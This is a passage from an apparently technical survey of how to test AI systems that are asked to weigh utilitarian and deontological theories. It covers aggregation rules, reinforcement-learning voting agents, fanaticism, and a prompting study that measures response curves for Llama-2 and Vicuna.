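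If the delegates fail to agree, they expect the plain lottery, worth 7 to the utilitarians and 3 to the deontologists. Several deals would be better for both sides. With 60 votes for B and 40 for C, the utilitarians expect 8.8 and the deontologists 3.2. With 44 for B and 56 for C, they expect about 8.3 and 4.5. B wins under the first deal and C under the second, so the parliament has no definite answer at 70/30 until somebody specifies how delegates bargain. Newberry and Ord concede that a full specification may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

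They favour a parliament partly because averaging rarely chooses a compromise. If C scored only 4 and 5 instead of 7 and 8, averaging wouldn't select it, whatever the weights and however each theory's scores were scaled. They count this against averaging because each extreme is dreadful according to one of the theories. A defender of averaging could answer that tossing a coin between B and K has expected scores of 5 and 5, at least as good as C for both theories. Whether that is convincing depends on how a coin toss compares with a guaranteed compromise.

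Newberry and Ord themselves raise a more technical problem, which needs at least three theories. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks X above Y above Z, the second Y above Z above X, and the third Z above X above Y. In pairwise votes X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, so the parliament's preferences form a cycle. Putting many decisions to the parliament at once reduces the problem, but the combined decision soon becomes too complicated to give any guidance.

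Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory. It chooses the option, or the lottery between options, that makes this product as large as possible:

(utilitarian score − utilitarian fallback)^w × (deontological score − deontological fallback)^(1 − w)

The fallback is the score each theory would get if bargaining failed, here taken to be the worst score in its column, which is 0. The formula then selects C at every weight from 0.2 to 0.7, so 70/30 is at the upper end of that range. Above 0.7 it selects a lottery between C and B, and B's chance rises steadily to one third at 80/20 and certainty at 100/0. Doubling the deontological scores doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every option. If C were unavailable, the formula would give the plain lottery, with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of K.

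This method avoids the exchange rate, but somebody must choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates and find none compelling. If the fallback is whatever the user would do anyway, and the user would keep the promise, the deontologist already has a perfect 10 and can accept nothing else. The formula then gives K at every utilitarian weight below 1.

The formula can also give a different answer when two decisions are combined. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, for which the donation matters far more, and a commonsense theory, for which the killing matters far more. Under the formula, she should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them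 together, she should let the two die and give to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. A model following the formula could therefore answer two dilemmas differently depending on whether a tester puts them in one conversation or asks them separately.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their proposal is worse than at least one version of averaging, though they think the proposal's greater resistance to fanaticism might count in its favour.

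### Which response curve to expect

These are the verdicts on the original three options at five utilitarian weights:

| Rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | K | C | C | C | B |
| My Favourite Theory | K | K | B | B | B |
| Weighted Borda | K | K | B | B | B |
| Weighted lottery, chance of B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Bargaining, fallback 0 | K 50%, C 50% | C | C | C | B 33%, C 67% |

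Only the lottery produces a diagonal, which is its correct target by definition. The same goes for anything a user can divide. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, published by the Happier Lives Institute, considers a donor whose moral theories disagree only about which charity to support, and a proposal to give 60% of the money to global health. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a related approach in which each theory receives resources in proportion to credence, and representatives of the theories can then bargain with them. Averaging instead sends all the money to the charity with the higher total if each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

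Reasons can also be split 70/30, because reasons for driving and reasons for keeping the promise can appear in the same answer. The request therefore needs no rule for choosing between them. Once the tester has settled how to count reasons, 70% means seven utilitarian reasons out of ten. The diagonal, where the measured share equals the requested share, is a sensible target as long as the case offers enough reasons of both kinds. On a dilemma with almost no duties at stake, a model could reach 30% deontological reasons only by padding.

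Under expected choice-worthiness, a single dilemma gives steps, and averaging over many dilemmas doesn't necessarily smooth them into a diagonal. Take dilemmas with two options, and let a be the number of points by which the utilitarian prefers B and b the number by which the deontologist prefers K. B wins when w × a is larger than (1 − w) × b, which happens above

w = b ÷ (a + b)

If the stakes are equal under both theories, the verdict switches at a utilitarian weight of 0.5. If they are nine times as high under utilitarianism, it switches at 0.1. At any requested weight, the share of utilitarian verdicts across the set is the share of dilemmas whose switching point is below that weight. The average curve is diagonal only if the switching points are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

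A typical collection of dilemmas doesn't guarantee that. A set might contain 60 dilemmas about lies that save lives, which all switch to the utilitarian verdict at a utilitarian weight of 0.1, and 40 about killings that bring a small benefit, which all switch at 0.8. A model that averages perfectly would give utilitarian verdicts on the same 60% of the set at both 30/70 and 70/30. Over the full range of weights, its curve would be 17 percentage points from the diagonal on average, and a calibration test would count that whole gap as error.

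Rescaling can remove these differences. If each theory scores its better option 10 and its worse one 0, a and b are equal in every two-option dilemma. Every switch then falls at 0.5, and the average curve is a step. Takeshita and colleagues divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the available actions. With only two actions, this also makes a and b equal, and their formula becomes a weighted majority vote. A step can therefore be the correct curve even for a model that averages.

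A diagonal average is ambiguous as well, since it could come from a lottery or from averaging on a well-spread set of dilemmas. Repeating one dilemma at one weight distinguishes the two, because a lottery will give verdicts that vary between runs, while averaging will give the same verdict every time, except in ties.

### Checks that need no correct answer

Some tests don't require deciding what a 70/30 weighting should produce. The simplest is unanimity, which requires that the verdict not change with the weights when both theories agree on a dilemma. More generally, a model should never choose an option if both theories score the same alternative higher. Averaging with fixed weights always passes, because an option that scores higher under both theories also has the higher weighted average.

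A model can fail by changing the weights from option to option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose doing this on purpose, for instance when a robot can predict the results of one action less reliably than those of another. In their example a firefighting robot chooses between two rooms:

| | Left: weight | Left: score | Right: weight | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
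| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the right room wins because more of its weight falls on the theory that gives higher scores in both rooms. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. But this result is a failure in a test of requested weights, because the user asked for the same 70/30 split throughout.

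Two other rules can also violate unanimity, though less seriously. The simplest form of the favourite-theory rule allows either of two options when the favourite theory ranks them equally, even if the other theory forbids one. Gustafsson and Torpman's full version avoids this by then consulting the theory with the next-highest weight. A lottery respects unanimity in any single dilemma but can violate it across several. Jenny's two coin tosses have an average value of 0 under both of her theories, while the package she could have chosen has a value of 9 under both.

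Monotonicity can also be checked without an answer key. For two theories on fixed scales, expected choice-worthiness guarantees it, and the proof is short. Suppose a model chooses x at weight w and y at a higher utilitarian weight v. Let u be the utilitarian score of y minus that of x, and let d be the same difference in deontological scores. Because x won at w and y won at v,

w × u + (1 − w) × d ≤ 0

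v × u + (1 − v) × d ≥ 0

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (v − w) × (u − d) ≥ 0, so u is at least as large as d. If u were negative, d would be negative too, and the second line would be false. So u can't be negative, which means raising the utilitarian weight never leads to a verdict with a lower utilitarian score. The proof also works with three or more theories if the other theories' weights stay in the same proportions, because the tester can then treat those theories as one combined theory.

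The scales must stay fixed across requests, and a language model that rescores the options each time may not keep them fixed. If it halves the deontological scores at 70/30 and doubles them at 80/20, it recommends B at the lower utilitarian weight and C at the higher one, which is a violation even though each answer averages correctly. A parliament could commit the same violation if its delegates made different deals at different weights. For a lottery, testers need to compare frequencies instead of single answers, because chance alone can produce what looks like a violation. A perfect lottery run once at 60/40 and once at 70/30 would select B and then K in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of cases.

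The last check is whether a request that gives one theory all the weight, such as 100% utilitarianism and 0% deontology, gets the same verdict as a request that names only that theory. All the rules above pass because the other theory has no weight. A model would fail if it still gave some weight to an outlook of its own, such as a trained reluctance to recommend breaking promises. 95/5 is worth testing as well as 100/0, because the bargaining formula with keeping the promise as its fallback selects B at exactly 100/0 but K just below it.

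### Reasonableness instead of ground truth

Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluations of moral competence generally should move in this direction. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard, 28 measured consistency, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. They object to reference standards because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Combining many people's judgments into one standard requires an aggregation method, but different methods give different standards, and nothing settles which to use. The combined judgments may even be inconsistent, as in the parliament whose preferences formed a cycle.

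They would instead ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable person. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, have adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Users should also be able to steer it towards their own moral outlook, within common-sense limits.

This approach fits mixed requests well, since nobody has to choose between B and C on Saturday. But it is a weak test of whether a model follows the weights. A reasonable friend might advise B, C or K, so a model could ignore the weights and still stay within the acceptable range. The common-sense limits can also conflict with fidelity to the requested theories. Most people may find a strict Kantian answer to the dying woman who asks where her husband is unreasonable, and softening it would make it more reasonable but less Kantian. Somebody also has to decide where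 the acceptable range ends, which brings back a little of the ground truth that the approach was meant to avoid.

Judging a model's reasons would help only if those reasons produced its verdict. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that tested whether a model's stated justification had produced its answer.

Meeting the conditions of unanimity, monotonicity and agreement at the ends doesn't show that a model is using the weights correctly either. A model that turned fully utilitarian as soon as the utilitarian weight passed 5% would meet all three. It would even be averaging correctly on a scale where the utilitarian's preferences are always nineteen times as strong as the deontologist's. For 70/30 to have a single right answer, the tester has to supply both the scores and the rule in the request. With the original scores and an instruction to choose the option with the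 highest weighted average, the answer on Saturday is C, and the test then measures whether the model can carry out a stated procedure.

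## Artificial agents whose moral weights enter a formula

Some artificial agents have the ethical theories' scores and a rule for combining them built in. A programmer enters the weights and a formula turns them into an action, so a tester can calculate what the agent should do at weights of 60/40 or 70/30 and then check whether it does.

### An agent with two sets of rewards

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built the most detailed of these agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate choice-worthiness function for each ethical theory. Each function scores an action based on the situation in which the agent takes it and the situation that follows. Each theory also has a weight.

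Some actions matter mostly for what they make possible later, so the agent learns a forecast for each theory, called Q, of the total score that theory will give from now on if the agent takes a certain action. The forecast must be calculated on the basis that later moves will follow the compromise between the theories. In one task, the agent could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but only after lying to a guard. When each theory's forecast was calculated as if that theory would control every later move, the utilitarian forecast gave the lie a high score because it included the expected push, but deontology then outvoted the push. The agent often lied and saved nobody, which was not the best result under either theory. With the right forecasts this almost never happened. Single-step dilemmas can't reveal this mistake.

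The agent is in a small grid where a trolley moves one square to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander. Otherwise it hits X people, where X is from 1 to 10.

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −X |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, and the deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes.

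The trained networks take the moral weights as an input, so Ecoffet and Lehman could change those weights without retraining. They recorded the agent's choice at 300 weights for each of 300 values of X, which shows where the choice switches far more precisely than a test at a few weights could.

If the agent takes a weighted average of the scores, it diverts the trolley whenever the utilitarian weight is above 1/X. With five people at risk, that threshold is 0.2. As in the Saturday case, rescaling one theory moves the threshold. It rises to 0.71 if the deontological scores are ten times as large. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to be proportional to its weight, whatever the scale of its scores, so they tried two voting methods.

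### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network and the same budget of votes for an episode (one run through the task). At every step, each network casts votes for or against the available actions, which uses up part of its budget. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' weights, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. The networks train against each other, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no network can do better by changing only its own votes.

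With one trolley problem per episode, the agent always followed the theory with more weight, however many people were at risk. With 45% of the weight on utilitarianism, it would let the trolley hit ten people rather than divert it towards one. Saving votes had no benefit, so the networks gave a mild preference the same support as a strong one. In episodes with two trolley problems, the number of people at risk in the second was unknown during the first. The networks then sometimes saved votes on a low-stakes first problem, and the number of people at risk began to affect the agent's choices.

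Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In a second grid world, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian scores for these options were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but apart from small glitches the agent only pushed the man or did nothing. It sometimes compromised when the networks had trained without information about which theory they would face, so part of the problem was that each network could predict its opponent too well.

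These results come from one training run per variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. When the switching points kept moving during training, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they judged closest to equilibrium. The failure in the single trolley problem doesn't depend much on that choice, because it follows from the incentives.

### Variance voting

Variance voting leaves no room for tactics, because each theory's votes have to match its forecasts:

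vote for an action = weight × (Q for that action − average Q over all available actions) ÷ spread

The spread is the square root of the average variance, and it measures how much a theory's forecasts typically differ between actions across all the situations the agent meets. Because one spread covers all these situations, utilitarianism gets a bigger vote in a dilemma with ten people at risk than in one with two.

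The table shows the utilitarian weight above which the agent diverts the trolley. The figures for averaging and variance voting are hand calculations that assume one decision per episode and values of X spread evenly from 1 to 10. Episodes in the real grid worlds take several moves, so the learned switching points may differ somewhat.

| Rule | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
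| Averaging, deontological scores × 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Nash voting, one dilemma | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance voting | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Variance voting gives the same answers when the deontological scores are ten times as large, because their spread grows by the same factor. It also produces the compromise in the second grid world. By the same kind of calculation, with X at 5, the agent does nothing below a utilitarian weight of about 0.31, diverts the trolley between 0.31 and 0.80, and pushes the man above 0.80. With X at 10, the agent starts diverting the trolley at a weight of about 0.14.

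The drawback is that the right answer to one dilemma depends on the others the agent meets. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, the utilitarian spread would be much larger, and the switching point for five people would rise from 0.57 to about 0.93. A tester therefore needs to know the full set of dilemmas, as well as the scores and weights, to determine what the agent should do.

An option that nobody wants can also change the answer, as going back to bed did in the Saturday case. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that scores −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. The agent never chose this action, but it now did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Adding the action widens the spread of utilitarian scores far more than the spread of deontological scores, which shrinks the utilitarian votes on the other options.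 In the simplified calculation, the switching point for five people rises from 0.57 to 0.89, so an agent weighted 70/30 toward utilitarianism diverts the trolley without the doomsday option and does nothing with it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving such options out when calculating the spread, which would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if a third theory with a tiny weight favored doomsday. Nash voting gave the same answers with and without the extra option.

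This trade-off is partly unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule without chance or a dictator can always both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting respects unanimity once training has settled. They suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options and doesn't always respect unanimity.

### A theory with 1% of the weight

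The scale problem is worst when a theory with very little weight determines the whole decision, which philosophers call fanaticism. In the example by Szabo and colleagues, a robot in a burning building has time for only one room. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

| | Left room | Right room |
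|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score (weight 0.99) | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological score (weight 0.01) | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted average | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The utilitarian prefers the left room because the robot can expect to save two people there instead of one. The deontologist prefers the right room because of an overriding duty to the person in plain view. The weighted average favours the right room at any utilitarian weight below about 0.9999. Someone who tested this robot at 10/90, 50/50 and 90/10 would get the same verdict each time and might conclude that it ignores the weights, even though it averages them correctly.

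Szabo and colleagues prove that, under averaging, one theory added to any set of theories can determine the ranking of the options if its scores are extreme enough, however small its weight. They propose two replacements for averaging. One is a trimmed average, which sorts the theories by their scores for an option and drops the highest and lowest up to a chosen share of the weight, such as 10% at each end. In the example, this removes deontology, so the robot goes left. The other compares the options' weighted median scores, which no theory with less than half the weight can control through extreme scores.

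Neither replacement works well for a request that mixes two theories. The median follows whichever theory has more than half the weight, so the 30% in a 70/30 request has no effect. With 10% trimming, deontology has no influence on the robot at a weight of 0.09 but fully determines its behavior at 0.11. Trimming only moves the sudden switch from a utilitarian weight of 0.9999 to 0.90. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding fanaticism makes a rule less sensitive to stakes, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. This compromise is more promising with many theories that each have a small share of the weight.

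Choosing a theory at random doesn't avoid the problem either. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory that has 0.1% of the weight and favours a disastrous action, such as shutting down the internet forever. An agent that picks a theory by lottery at each step would have a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps.

### Weights that change with the context

All these rules keep the weights fixed. Szabo and Modgil defend changing them from option to option, arguing that surveys usually measure people's support for a theory with simplified scenarios that leave out the circumstances. In their main example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. The robot starts with weights of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology.

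Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. But the robot has little time and a small computer, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian score for the left room a reliability of 0.1, and every other score a reliability of 1. For the left room, the adjustment is:

- utilitarianism: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
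- deontology: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40
- divide both by their sum, 0.46, to get about 0.13 and 0.87

The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the weight and the reliability instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

The adjustment doesn't change the decision in this example. The utilitarian scores are 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the deontological scores are 0 and 3. The right room wins by 1.2 to 0.13 with the adjusted weights, and by 1.2 to 0.6 without them. The adjustment would change the decision at 80/20, where the left room wins by 0.8 to 0.6 with the original weights and the right room wins by 0.6 to 0.29 with the adjusted ones.

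A robot that goes right at 80/20 may or may not have followed the request, depending on what the user meant by the weights. If they express how far the user trusts each theory's guidance in general, the robot can reasonably trust a theory less when it depends on a poor forecast. If they express how much the user cares about well-being compared with duty, lowering the utilitarian weight is a mistake, because a poor forecast is no reason to care less about diabetics. The robot should instead account for the doubt in the utilitarian score, where it can multiply the lives at stake by the chance that the blockade lasts. Lowering the weight as well would count the doubt twice.

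The multiplication rule is also technically flawed, because its decisions depend on where each theory puts its zero, which is usually arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both utilitarian scores gives −2 for the left room and −3 for the right. The utilitarian still prefers the left room by one point, and fixed weights would leave the decision unchanged. With the adjusted weights, the left room now wins at 60/40, scoring −0.26 against −0.6 for the right, because reducing the weight on a negative score raises the total. Szabo and Modgil present their rules as simple illustrations and don't claim that agents ought to adjust weights this way.

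A tester can still check an adjustment if the agent discloses it. In the hospital case, a reliability of 0.1 should move the switching point from a utilitarian weight of 0.75 to about 0.87. If an agent switches at 0.87 without explanation, the cause could be a sensible adjustment or a hidden bias against utilitarianism, and the tester can't tell which from the verdicts alone. An agent that talks to its user could also ask before adjusting. Szabo and Modgil describe an assistant that helps a woman choose a holiday by reminding her that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She changes the weights herself, replying that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she'll hardly be in her room.

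### Theory scores from language models

Researchers wrote the scores for the grid worlds and the robots by hand, but a chatbot would need scores for whatever dilemma a user types in. Some systems get these scores from language models, one theory at a time, and combine them with a formula. A tester can then check each theory's scores before they are combined, hold them fixed while changing the weights, and recalculate the verdict. If the 70/30 answer is wrong, the tester can tell whether a score or the combination caused the mistake. This isn't possible with a single prompted model that returns only its final advice.

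Takeshita and colleagues built a system of this kind from three copies of DeBERTa, a small language model. They trained one copy on each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of the ETHICS dataset, and averaged the results. The combination answered 82% of the dataset's commonsense morality questions correctly, compared with 72% to 77% for the separate models. But they gave the theories equal weights, so the experiment can't show how changing the weights affects the answers. They also didn't test moral dilemmas, where the theories are most likely to disagree.

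Other systems don't accept a user's weights. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, had GPT-4o-mini rate possible actions from five moral perspectives and used the combined ratings to train a reinforcement-learning agent. The method for combining them comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors, and it automatically gives less influence to a perspective that conflicts with the others. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but a user who asks for 30% deontology presumably wants it to count when it disagrees. Dubey and colleagues mention a weighted average as an alternative, which would accept such a request. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) only lets people rank theories or declare them equal, so a user can't request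 a 70/30 split.

The theory scores in all these systems are largely untested. Takeshita and colleagues had three doctoral students in philosophy check their theory models, which passed 42 of 44 checks, but the cases were simple. Some of the scores also represent the theories crudely. The virtue model, for example, finds the character trait that best fits an action, then scores the action by how positive the word for that trait sounds.

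Scores for harder cases vary a lot between models. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four language models, all from 2024 or earlier, rate 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit separately under each of five theories. They combined the ratings into a consensus and measured each model's agreement with it by an F1 score out of 100. Agreement ranged from 38 to 79 for deontology and from 42 to 78 for utilitarianism. Even a high score doesn't show that a model applied the theory correctly, because the consensus comes from the same four models.

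Small errors in the scores can change a verdict when the options are close. In the Saturday case, the compromise beats breaking the promise by 7.3 to 7.0 at 70/30. If a language model scored the compromise 6 instead of 8 on deontology, the compromise's total would drop to 6.7, and the system would recommend breaking the promise even though it had applied the requested weights exactly.

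## Weights written in the prompt: eleven settings on everyday dilemmas

Someone who asks a chatbot for a 70/30 weighting states it in words rather than setting it in a formula, and only an experiment can show what the model does with those words. Yuan and colleagues presented the most direct such experiment in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wrote eleven different weightings into a prompt, mainly as a baseline for their own method, which edits activations.

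### The dilemmas and the answer format

The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The posts tend to be long and full of side details, so the team had GPT-4o-mini summarise them and tested the models on 495 summaries. These dilemmas are closer to what users ask about than trolley problems are, but the paper doesn't describe trying to pick posts where utilitarianism and deontology disagree.

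The model had to judge whether the narrator's behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable, then name the main ethical framework it relied on in one sentence beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". For weighted requests, the prompt also contained a block headed "Thinking Bias (use during reasoning)". At 70/30, this block listed deontology at 30% and utilitarianism at 70%. The block also included instructions to break close cases in favour of the higher-weight framework and not to mention the weights. The utilitarian weight ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

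The model writes its verdict before any reasons, so a bias to "use during reasoning" can affect only the model's internal computation before the verdict and the explanation after it.

The prompting results cover two small open models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The study's third model, Yi-1.5-6B-Chat from 2024, isn't in the prompting comparison.

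### How the study measured the response

The main measure comes from the middle of an answer. Once the model has written "From a", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Yuan and colleagues take the probabilities of the first token of "utilitarianism" and the first token of "deontology" and calculate:

utilitarian label probability = p(utilitarianism) ÷ (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology))

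If the model gives 0.45 to the first and 0.15 to the second, the result is 75%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.40, which belongs to other words.

A second measure is the share of usable answers in which the model names only utilitarianism. The researchers discard an answer if it doesn't open with a theory's name or if it analyses the case from both perspectives. This rule is awkward for mixed requests, because many users who ask for 70/30 would expect an answer that draws on both theories. The two measures give similar results. With no weights in the prompt, Llama's probability for the utilitarian label averaged 62%, and it wrote that label in 61% of usable answers. The figures for Vicuna were 81% and 82%.

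The paper summarises the response curve with the mean absolute error, Spearman's correlation and the monotonicity violation rate. It computes the error from the mean label probability at each weight, and computes the correlation and violation rate for each dilemma before averaging them.

### The two response curves

The paper gives its prompting results as deviations from the requested weight, such as +20.81 points for Llama at 70%. Adding each deviation to its weight recovers the curves:

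| Requested utilitarian weight (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: utilitarian label (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 76 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Vicuna: utilitarian label (%) | 0 | 8 | 23 | 44 | 75 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Yuan and colleagues call prompting "largely insensitive" on Llama. That is fair at the two ends of the range, where changing the requested weight makes almost no difference. But Llama is too sensitive in the middle, where the label probability rises by 81 points as the requested weight goes from 40% to 70%, nearly three times as fast as the weight. A model that ignored the weights would have stayed near 62% throughout. Llama used the numbers, but mostly to tell which theory had more weight.

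Vicuna's curve is less like a step than Llama's. It stays within 3 points of the diagonal up to 20%, then climbs too fast and is nearly flat from 60% onwards. Linear interpolation puts Vicuna's 50% crossing at a requested utilitarian weight of about 32%, compared with 53% for Llama. At 40/60, Vicuna names utilitarianism most of the time even though deontology has more weight. Its usual preference for the utilitarian label could explain this, but Llama also prefers that label when the prompt contains no weights, and Llama chose it only 37% of the time at 50/50. The prompt always lists deontology first, which might matter when the two weights are equal, and swapping the order would test this.

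The mean absolute error works out at 15.1 points for Llama and 17.4 for Vicuna. For comparison, a perfect step would score 18.2 at these eleven weights and a flat line at 50% would score 27.3. (The coarse grid helps the step, which is exactly right at 0, 50 and 100%.)

The prompted models almost never violated monotonicity. Their violation rates were 0.000 for Llama and 0.002 for Vicuna, lower than those of any activation-editing method in the comparison. Each of the 495 dilemmas had ten upward steps, giving 4,950 opportunities for a violation. If every dilemma counted, there were at most two violations for Llama and about ten for Vicuna.

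The Spearman correlations, 0.927 and 0.871, suggest that the response was not gradual. If the label probability rose at every step, the correlation would be exactly 1, however uneven the rises. Since the probability almost never fell, the lower scores must come mainly from ties, where different weights gave identical outputs. A dilemma would score about 0.93 if the four lowest weights all gave one value, the five highest gave another, and the remaining two gave different values in between. Rounding may have produced some of the ties, because the models ran at a numerical precision that can't separate probabilities very close to 100%.

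The mean curve may also look smoother than the curves for single dilemmas. Llama's 37% at 50/50 could come from a 37% probability for the utilitarian label on every post, or just as well from near-certainty about utilitarianism on 37% of the posts and about deontology on the rest.

### Is a step the wrong answer?

A step is correct under My Favourite Theory and an error under a lottery, whose target is the diagonal. The same answers can be compared with both targets, leaving out 50/50, where neither theory is the favourite:

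| Average error in percentage points | Llama | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the diagonal | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Compared with a step at 50% | 4.7 | 15.3 |

Llama and Vicuna are equally inaccurate when compared with the diagonal, but Llama is about three times as accurate as Vicuna when compared with the step. Vicuna's curve rises too early to match the step and too steeply to match the diagonal.

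The prompt made a step more likely because it had no instruction to assign labels in proportion to the weights. A model that decides close cases in favour of the higher-weight theory will keep choosing that theory if most of the cases are close, and many conflicts on the forum probably are. The model also labels each post without seeing its labels for the other 494. To give a theory 70% of the labels, it would have to choose at random with the right odds, which is hard for models even in tasks that don't involve ethics.

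The answer format pushes further in the same direction, because it asks for the *main* framework. Suppose a model draws seven of every ten reasons from utilitarianism on every post, which is what many users would mean by 70/30. The accurate label would then be utilitarianism in 100% of answers, and the study would record a 30-point error. A tester interested in the mix of reasons has to let the model give several and then count them, as Samway and colleagues did.

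The diagonal is still a reasonable target for simulating a population. But a prompt for that purpose should either say that the answers are meant to vary, or assign each simulated person one theory and leave the percentages out.

### What the label leaves out

Each answer contained a verdict, but the paper doesn't report how the verdicts changed with the weights. The label can follow the weights while the verdict stays the same. For example, suppose someone posts that they refused to lend a car to a brother who had been drinking. At 30/70, the model might call the refusal acceptable from a deontological perspective, because nobody has a duty to help a person do something reckless. At 70/30, it might call the refusal acceptable from a utilitarian perspective, because it prevented an accident.

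The number of verdicts that could change depends on how often the theories disagree. If they disagreed on 100 of the 495 posts, a model that applied both theories faithfully would change its verdict on only about 20% of the posts between the 0/100 and 100/0 settings, while the label went from 0 to 100%. Yuan and colleagues don't claim more than this. They say the decision points they look for inside the model are where it settles on a perspective to reason from, not a verdict.

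The justification doesn't always fit the theory that the answer names. Paid annotators read 100 answers from each model and found a match in 81 of Llama's and 85 of Vicuna's. If every mismatched justification belonged to the other theory, and mismatches were equally common for both labels, Llama's 91% utilitarian labels at 70/30 would correspond to about 75% utilitarian justifications, and its 0% at 0/100 to 19%. This is a rough illustration, because the annotators judged only whether the two matched, but the justifications could easily shift less with the requested weights than the labels do.

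A model can give a justification that fits the prompt and still reach a verdict that doesn't. Ding and colleagues found so many conflicts between verdict and explanation under their deontology prompt that they recommend using it only with a monitor that checks whether the two are consistent.

### Running the test on verdicts

A verdict-based version could use the same posts and the same eleven weights. The tester would again start with the pure requests, to find the posts on which the two verdicts reliably differ. The response curve should show the share of those posts on which the model gives the utilitarian verdict, not the share it calls "acceptable". The utilitarian verdict will be "acceptable" on some posts and "unacceptable" on others, so shifts in the share of "acceptable" answers would cancel out.

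Each post also has its own switching point, which a monotone model crosses only once. Repeated answers would show whether the verdict flips abruptly there or shifts gradually.

The prompt should either state a full combination rule or drop the line about close cases, which gives only part of one. Posts on which the theories agree should stay in the test as controls. The tester should also swap the order of the theories and the order of the two possible verdicts. One version should have the model reason before it decides, because whether reasoning came before or after the decision affected the choices in the experiment by Samway and colleagues. One pass over all 495 posts at the eleven settings requires 5,445 answers, and ten passes require 54,450.

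*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) uses several of these controls, although its dial changes the model's parameters rather than the prompt. In one example, the model chooses between keeping a promise to run a workshop for two people and running a different workshop for five. The 0% setting is the original model, 100% is a version trained to favour larger groups, and 50% averages the parameters of the two. The researchers record the model's choice at each setting. They also test cases where both considerations favour the same option, check whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered, and compare the dial with random parameter changes of the same size. At every setting, the model correctly identified which option kept the promise 100% of the time, so any change in its choice was not due to failing to recognise that option.

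### Three instructions on 41 dilemmas

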